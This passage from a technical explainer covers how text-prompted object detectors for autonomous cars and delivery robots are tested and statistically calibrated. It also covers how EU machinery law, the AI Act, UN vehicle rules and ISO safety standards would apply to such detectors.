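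The scoring has two flaws that a test of a detector should avoid. A model that correctly listed a pedestrian on the pavement would break the rules, and the program would count that person as invented. Because the program compares lists without locations, a model could also miss the pedestrian ahead, list a nonexistent one elsewhere and still get full marks. A text-prompted detector returns boxes, so its testers can check whether it found the right person.

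Mahawatta Dona and colleagues also tried a check that needs no labels, since a car on the road wouldn't have any. LLaVA listed the objects in each image five times, and GPT-4o judged whether the other four answers supported the first. The check rejected 305 of the 310 wrong answers, but it accepted only 57 of the 690 correct ones, or 8 percent. This part of the study evidently didn't require a correct answer to be an error-free list, since LLaVA produced only about 78 of those. Responses took six seconds on average, far too long for a moving car.

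An earlier study, *BetterCheck* (Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel et al., 2025), had models describe 500 images from Waymo's driving dataset three times each and then check their own sentences for consistency. GPT-4o accepted 91 percent of its correct sentences but also 59 percent of its incorrect ones, and LLaVA accepted 75 percent of its incorrect ones. LLaVA often described parking meters and fire hydrants that weren't there, and a consistency check will accept such an error if it appears in every description. The check also can't add a pedestrian that every description left out. Measured against Waymo's labels, GPT-4o missed 22 percent of the road users and LLaVA missed 44 percent.

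The 500 images also show why it is hard to count independent observations. They came from 20 driving scenarios, with 25 images from each. The researchers made sure the images differed, so they count as more than 20 observations. But if results depended entirely on the scenario, even a perfect score would support only an upper bound of about 14 percent on the failure rate.

### Choosing a threshold with a statistical guarantee

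The tests so far take the threshold as given. Conformal risk control is a method for choosing it from labelled images so that the expected error stays below a target $\alpha$. For each of $n$ calibration images, let $L_i(\tau)$ be the share of objects that the detector misses at threshold $\tau$. The method picks the highest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\tau) + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

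The extra 1 in the numerator is the worst possible share for the next image. With 999 images and a target of 10 percent, the shares may add up to at most 99. The guarantee then holds for a new image if it is exchangeable with the calibration images, which roughly means that it could just as well have been one of them.

The conformal guarantee is weaker than the bound in the previous part because it is an average over many possible calibration sets. The set a team collects could, by chance, produce unusually few misses, and the detector could then miss more often than the target at the threshold chosen from that set. With a target of 1 in 1,000, the conformal method can accept a threshold after 999 images without a miss, whereas the 95 percent bound requires about 3,000.

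Some conformal methods for detectors guarantee only that the box or the label is right for objects the detector has found, so a missed pedestrian doesn't violate the guarantee. Taylor and colleagues point out that missed objects do count when the method calibrates the confidence threshold on the share of objects missed. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) calibrates the threshold this way but sets no limit on false alarms.

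Taylor and colleagues measured how many false alarms come with the guarantee, using YOLOv8, a closed-set detector. With a target of 20 percent missed objects and a threshold calibrated on clear days, the detector missed 28 to 36 percent at night. Separate thresholds for each condition brought the misses back to the target, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image at night. In daytime fog, rain, snow and sand, on a different dataset, they produced 1.6 to 6.2 per image. No planner could use the night-time output directly, so this detector needs better training or another sensor before it can work at night. Separate thresholds also require the car to identify the current condition, and the researchers' camera-based weather estimators could not reliably identify fog.

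Correlated recordings also break the exchangeability assumption. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own data, which contains many frames from each simulated drive. Its monitor still flagged 88 to 90 percent of the unsafe cases in new scenarios, close to its 90 percent target, but without exchangeability that rate is not guaranteed.

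### What happens to the guarantee when the list changes

Adding a name to an open-vocabulary model's list can invalidate its calibration even if the images stay the same. Munim, Saiem and Adnan (2026), in *Calibrate Once, Grow the Vocabulary*, showed this with segmentation models, which assign names to every pixel. They used a list of 150 names to choose a threshold at which the correct name would be missing for at most 10 percent of pixels. When they extended the list to 845 names and kept the threshold, the rate rose to between 13.8 and 15.4 percent for two families of models. It exceeded 10 percent in all 500 random splits of the data.

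One cause is that the model CAT-Seg keeps only the 256 best-scoring names in each part of the image, so new names can push out the correct one. This is hard to notice from the output. In one version, the average number of names per pixel rose only from 1.91 to 2.16, but meeting the target required 3.47. A third family, SED, instead returned far more names than it needed.

Recalibrating for the new list solves the problem if the team knows the list in advance. For lists that change during use, Munim and colleagues score each name against a fixed bank of several hundred reference names instead of against the other names in the list. Adding names then doesn't change the scores of the original names, so the guarantee for them still holds. One version of CAT-Seg took 3.7 times as long per image with this change.

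Three versions of Grounding DINO, calibrated on COCO's 80 names, stayed within the 10 percent error target without any fix, although nothing guaranteed that they would. Their error rates were 9.0 to 9.8 percent after the list grew to 1,204 names. But an error here is a missing name, which a detector can avoid by giving each object many names. One version gave 95 on average. Scoring against a fixed bank gives Grounding DINO a guarantee too, but the researchers state that it is "not one of object recall", because at the lowest threshold the method counts an object as covered even if no box surrounds it. A robot's makers couldn't use this result as evidence that Grounding DINO finds 90 percent of people.

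A model with an average guarantee can also get one hazard wrong almost every time. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (Sharma and Dutta, 2026) tested CLIP and similar classifiers on sketches after calibrating them on other images. The classifiers returned a set of names for each sketch, which included the right one about 86 percent of the time overall but almost never for the worst class. Calibrating each class on sketches helped considerably but required labels for every class. That is practical for a hazard list of five prompts, so the team should calibrate each one separately.

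These guarantees don't cover objects that nobody named. According to *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025), existing conformal methods assume a finite list of labels known in advance. *CoSMO* (2026) relaxes this assumption for a walking robot by letting the list of hazards grow as the robot meets new objects and an expert gives feedback on them. In 2,195 simulated episodes, the robot started without hazard categories but had 61.6 percent fewer collisions with semantic hazards than one that relied on geometry alone. The expert's feedback can arrive late, so the robot may have to pass a new object before it is told whether the object is dangerous. CoSMO's guarantee also doesn't yet account for uncertainty in that feedback.

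## What standards and laws require before such a detector can be relied on

The delivery robot's makers may not get to decide whether their test results are good enough. The law lets manufacturers declare some products safe themselves, but for others an outside body must examine the evidence first. In both cases, the declaration or approval covers a vehicle, a machine or a safety component in a stated use, not a model such as SAM 3 or a word such as "person" by itself.

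### Who judges the evidence

Laws determine which products need evidence before sale and who judges that evidence. Engineers write standards through bodies such as ISO to describe methods that the profession accepts as good practice. A company can usually use a different method if it shows that the result is as safe. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), authorities presume that a machine that meets a "harmonised" standard also meets the legal requirements covered by that standard.

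For a robot sold in the EU, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer assesses the risks and decides which functions will reduce them. If the detector is there to prevent collisions with people, it is part of a safety function.
2. The manufacturer designs the protective measures, tests them and compiles the technical documentation.
3. If the law lists the product in a higher-risk category, a notified body may have to examine it. This is an independent organisation that a national government has authorised to assess products.
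4. The manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the product, and attaches the CE mark.
5. National inspectors can later demand the documents and order a recall.

| Product | Who judges the evidence | What the approval covers |
|---|---|---|
| Car in Europe | A national approval authority | The vehicle type |
| Robot outside the higher-risk categories | The robot's manufacturer | The whole machine |
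| Robot in the category for embedded machine-learning safety systems | A notified body | The embedded safety system |
| Safety sensor sold separately | Its manufacturer or a notified body | The sensor |

The third row follows the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), in which the notified bodies agreed to assess only the embedded system in such machines. The robot's manufacturer remains responsible for the rest. The table does not mention the company that trained the detector. A robot maker that downloads Grounding DINO and builds a safety function on it has to supply the evidence itself.

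### Four automotive standards and one missed person

Suppose a car's query list contains "pedestrian", and the detector gives someone lying on the road a score just below the threshold. The main automotive standards cover different aspects of this failure.

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. It would apply if a memory error corrupted the stored embedding or a developer loaded an embedding from the wrong text encoder. But if everything worked as designed and the detector missed a person lying down because the score was too low, there may be no malfunction, unless the specification explicitly includes people lying down and the miss therefore violates a written requirement.

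ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault. When a detector misses a person who is lying down, one possible cause is an insufficient specification, where nobody stated that people lying down count as pedestrians. Another is insufficient performance, where the team did state this but the model can't recognise them. The person's posture is the "triggering condition" in both cases, but the remedies differ. An insufficient specification needs a better definition and new tests, while insufficient performance may need a different prompt, more training or another sensor. The team also has to search for unknown triggering conditions.

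ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI to these two standards. It covers safety requirements for the AI component, the data used to train and test it, and monitoring after release. A team following it would check whether its data contained enough people lying down. The team can check its own test images, but often not the images somebody else used to train the model.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The carmaker would have to show in its safety case that the car avoids people on the road in any posture. An independent assessor then checks the argument for flaws. UL 4600 sets no minimum recall, so the carmaker has to set its own and justify it.

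None of the four was written with text prompts in mind. The current edition of ISO 26262 dates from 2018, before any family of text-prompted detectors existed. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues argue that driving functions based on vision-language models fall outside ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 because the standards give little concrete guidance on verifying them. Their criticism of the verification guidance is fair, but a carmaker still has to look for hazards whatever kind of model it chooses.

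Pretrained models fit badly into the rules for reused software. ISO 26262 allows a team to reuse a component if the team has the component's requirements and evidence that the component meets them. A downloaded detector typically comes with benchmark scores but no safety requirements, so the team has to write the requirements itself and test the detector against them.

### Approval of automated vehicles

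In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers will need a safety case and a safety management system (company-wide procedures for finding and controlling risks).

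The version of the rules that European-style vehicle approval would use is still a draft. It will be numbered UN Regulation 185 and can't enter into force before late January 2027. An official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the countries in its 1958 vehicle agreement six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. The notice conflicts with a report in Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade publication, that the rules would take effect in around a month.

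GlobalAutoRegs lists the regulation as covering passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles, so a small delivery robot on a pavement would probably fall outside it. For a car, the authority would approve the vehicle type with its automated driving system, and the text-prompted detector would be a small part of the safety argument. The carmaker's safety management system would then handle changes to the query list, because it has to catch any change that undermines the approved argument.

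In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal vehicle safety standards, and the federal regulator can order a recall afterwards. Under those standards, no authority would examine the query list before sale.

### When a robot needs a notified body

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, applies from 20 January 2027. It covers most robots sold for work, but excludes road vehicles covered by the EU's type-approval law. It also excludes machines built specially for temporary research use in laboratories, so many prototypes in research papers do not have to meet it.

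The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* summarises six categories of product that always need third-party assessment. Two of them cover safety components and embedded systems that use machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether these categories include a detector whose weights and query list no longer change.

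Intertek (2025), a testing company, reads "self-evolving" broadly. In its view, the term covers a network that learned its behaviour before sale, even if its weights stay fixed afterwards, because regulators are concerned about learned behaviour in general. This would include detectors adapted from large pretrained models. By contrast, Boy and Juncker (2024), in *Control systems in the new regulation*, treat machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as separate properties. A detector with frozen weights uses machine learning but arguably doesn't evolve.

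The narrow reading fits the wording better, since "self-evolving" would add nothing if every trained network qualified. Intertek also sells assurance services, so it has a commercial interest in the broad reading. The official guide has not settled which reading applies. An expert group approved four chapters of it on 5 November 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, but the draft on AI safety functions was not among them because its editors had not fully agreed on it. The guide will not be legally binding even when it is finished.

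Even under the narrow reading, a frozen detector may need a notified body if a company sells it separately as a protective device for detecting people, because it then falls into another listed category. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) explains that manufacturers in that category can declare conformity themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. Participants at the April meeting were still worried about how well existing standards covered AI. The dispute over "self-evolving" therefore matters most when a robot maker builds the detector into its own machine.

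### Robot and sensor standards

Several standards apply to a robot at once. ISO 12100 describes risk assessment for all machines, ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks. ISO 13849-1 rates the reliability of safety functions from performance level a to e. Level d, which is common where a mobile machine has to detect people, requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below one in a million per hour.

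A rough calculation shows how far a text-prompted detector is from that. If a robot has $n$ encounters per hour with someone in its path and the detector misses a share $m$ of them, the rate of dangerous misses is

$$\lambda = n\,m$$

With one encounter an hour and the delivery robot's permitted miss rate of 1 in 1,000, $\lambda$ is $10^{-3}$ per hour, a thousand times the limit for level d. The proximity sensor catches 99 percent of the misses, which lowers the rate to $10^{-5}$ per hour, still ten times the limit. The comparison is approximate, because the performance level mainly concerns hardware failures, and a network can miss a person while all its hardware works. But it helps explain why designers normally use a certified laser scanner for this job.

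Under IEC 61496, the standard for light curtains and laser scanners, testers check a scanner with test pieces of a specified size and reflectivity. If the scanner detects a dark, narrow cylinder at the required distance, it should also detect anyone's leg at that distance. No test piece can represent everything that the prompt "person" should cover, so the makers of a text-prompted detector need evidence from many varied encounters instead. IEC TS 62998, a more flexible specification for sensors that protect people, may suit new sensor types better, but it doesn't remove the need for that evidence.

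Machine builders have some guidance on machine learning. IBF Solutions lists ISO/TR 22100-5, on machine learning and machine safety, and ISO/IEC TR 5469, on functional safety and AI. Both are technical reports, which inform engineers but set no requirements for a product to meet.

### How the AI Act treats cars and machines

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI, including risk management, data quality and record-keeping. It applies to cars and machines such as robots mostly through other laws, even when their safety systems use neural networks.

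An annex to the EU AI Act divides EU product laws into Sections A and B. Products covered by Section A laws must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to products covered by Section B laws, and the laws for each sector have to incorporate the high-risk requirements. Vehicle type-approval laws are in Section B, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, shows them among the laws the Act amends. Carmakers will therefore encounter the AI requirements in future vehicle rules.

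In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act. The European Commission now has to add corresponding AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of an affected product. In principle, its manufacturer will no longer need separate assessments under the two laws.

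| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Machinery moves to Section B of the AI Act's annex |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies |
| Late January 2027 | Earliest date for UN Regulation 185 |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk duties begin for listed uses such as remote biometric identification |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in Section A products, and the new AI requirements for machinery must apply by then |

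For about 18 months, some machine-learning safety functions may need assessment by a notified body while the detailed AI requirements for machinery do not yet apply. The Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements still apply during that time. Once AI Act standards are available, manufacturers can also use them until there are standards specific to machinery.

The AI requirements cover only high-risk systems. In a machine, these are AI safety components in products that need third-party assessment. The unsettled meaning of "self-evolving" therefore affects both whether a notified body has to examine a robot maker's detector and whether the new AI requirements will apply to it.

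### Training data nobody can inspect

Three parties share the work of keeping the detector safe: the supplier that trains the model, the integrator that builds it into a robot, and the operator that uses the robot. Under EU machinery law, the integrator usually counts as the manufacturer and signs the declaration of conformity, even though it may know the least about how the supplier trained the model to recognize a prompt such as "wheelchair".

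An integrator can ask the supplier for a description of the training data, a list of known weaknesses and advance notice of changes, and can put these duties in the contract. A supplier that gives its model away has little reason to agree.

Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, authorities can in some cases demand the source code or programming logic in the technical documentation. An inspector could read a conventional controller's code to find out when the machine stops, but a detector's code describes only the network's calculations, and what it recognizes as a "wheelchair" depends on the trained weights. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the integrator's own test encounters.

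### A supplier update that shifts meanings

Suppose the supplier releases a new model and calls it an improvement because it scores higher on LVIS. The robot company has not changed its prompt, but the phrase "wheelchair" now also matches office chairs, and a few real wheelchairs score below the old threshold.

The Machinery Regulation would make such a change easier to trace. A machine has to identify the software it needs to operate safely, record changes to that software or its configuration, and keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. But the log would only show that version 5 replaced version 4, not that the detector now counts different objects as wheelchairs, so the integrator still has to repeat the tests for every hazard.

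These duties also make it hard to base a safety function on a model that runs on the supplier's servers, because the supplier could replace the model without uploading anything to the robot. A stored copy with fixed weights avoids this, and the integrator decides when to replace it. If a notified body has certified the system, the integrator must also report changes that could affect its conformity. According to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, the certificate is valid for at most five years.

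### An operator who edits the prompts

Suppose a warehouse manager, annoyed by needless stops, deletes "sleeping bag" from the robot's list. The manager's company might become legally responsible for the robot if the deletion counts as a "substantial modification" under the European Union's Machinery Regulation. Anyone who makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's obligations, except private users who modify a machine for their own use.

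A change to a robot's prompt counts as a substantial modification only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also make certain further protection necessary, such as a new protective device that requires changes to the safety control system. Deleting a prompt clearly increases the risk, but if restoring the prompt would fix the problem, the robot may need no new protective device, and the deletion may not count as a substantial modification.

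Control systems must also prevent operators from changing settings or rules where that could lead to a hazardous situation. If the manager could delete a hazard from an ordinary menu, the robot's manufacturer has probably already broken this requirement. The manufacturer should lock the hazard list and give operators a separate list for search targets. The operator still has duties under workplace safety law, such as using the robot only in the approved conditions and reporting near misses.

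### A fragment of a safety case

Part of the delivery robot's safety case might support the claim that the robot hits at most one in 100,000 people lying in its path. The numbers and evidence here are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses at most 1 in 1,000 people lying down | 3,000 varied, staged encounters without a miss | Volunteers may not look like someone who has collapsed |
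| The proximity sensor prevents a collision in 99 percent of those misses | 300 encounters with the detector switched off and no collision | These are not the encounters that the detector would have missed |
| The robot runs the tested configuration | Matching version numbers and stored embeddings | An urgent security fix could force a change before retesting |
| Operators can't weaken the hazard list | Locked list, with operators' phrases in a separate pass | Service technicians can still replace the file |
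| The robot stays in daylight or on lit streets without snow | Light sensor, weather data and a map of permitted streets | A street lamp may fail while the robot is passing |

Together, the claims about the detector and the sensor give the required 1 in 100,000. The team is 95 percent confident in each claim, so it can be at least 90 percent confident that both hold. An assessor might ask for higher confidence when the harm is a serious injury.

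The most serious gap is in the evidence for the sensor. The detector missed nobody in 3,000 encounters, so the test could not show whether the sensor catches people the detector misses. A person under a dark blanket might be hard for both to detect. The team could recreate encounters that earlier versions of the detector missed and run the sensor on them. If the sensor stopped the robot in only 90 percent of them, the rate would rise to 1 in 10,000, and the claim would fail even though the detector was no worse.

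### Advisory use or a safety-rated function

Engineers who want these detectors to stay advisory would let them make a robot more careful but give them no credit in the safety calculation, so the robot has to be safe enough with the detector switched off. A bad prompt then reduces the extra protection but can't invalidate the safety argument. The team can also add a prompt the day after a near miss, without waiting for thousands of encounters or a new certificate. This flexibility is the main reason to use an open vocabulary, and most of it is lost when the list of prompts is certified and frozen.

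The advisory approach works well for a person in front of a robot with a certified laser scanner. It works less well for glass doors and rolling carts, since the other sensors may give no useful warning of them. A robot that must be safe without its detector has to stay out of places with such hazards, or move so slowly that a collision or fall does little harm. People may also come to depend on an advisory function. If a site manager stops fencing off ladders because the robot usually avoids them, a miss becomes more dangerous than the designers assumed.

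Calling a detector advisory doesn't settle its legal status either. Under the amended EU AI Act, a component counts as a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure endangers people or property. A detector that finds a tray of fruit for a household robot would normally meet neither condition. A supplier could describe a ladder detector as a convenience, but it would still count as a safety component if its failure endangered people.

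The argument for safety-rated use starts with a much narrower system, such as a warehouse robot with one camera model, constant lighting, a low speed limit, fixed weights and a locked list of four hazards. Because the list is locked, the detector runs as a closed-set network. Engineers can't fully explain how it works, but they can't fully explain a conventional pedestrian detector either. If 3,000 independent encounters per hazard are good evidence for the conventional detector, it would be inconsistent to reject the same evidence for this one because its hazards were specified by text prompts. Giving the detector no safety credit could also leave the robot with no warning at all of some hazards.

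This argument is sound as long as conditions stay fixed. Warehouses change their packaging, shelves and work clothes, and tests on last year's scenes may not cover this year's. The integrator would need to monitor the site and withdraw the safety claim when conditions change. The argument also depends on the required miss rate, because a serious test programme could support a rate of 1 in 1,000, but hardly the 1 in 100,000 needed for a hazard that no other sensor detects.

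Companies and researchers have publicly described mostly advisory uses of these detectors. Boston Dynamics states that its hazard service for Spot is not a safety system. Mavridou and colleagues wrote in 2025 that unsolved problems "currently prevent certification" of learned components in safety-critical applications. Neither source surveyed the certificates issued by notified bodies and other assessors, so a certified safety function that uses a text-prompted detector may exist. A robot maker trying to build one now would have the best chance with a frozen list of prompts in a controlled building, where a certified scanner provides most of the protection and the detector has to supply only the rest.
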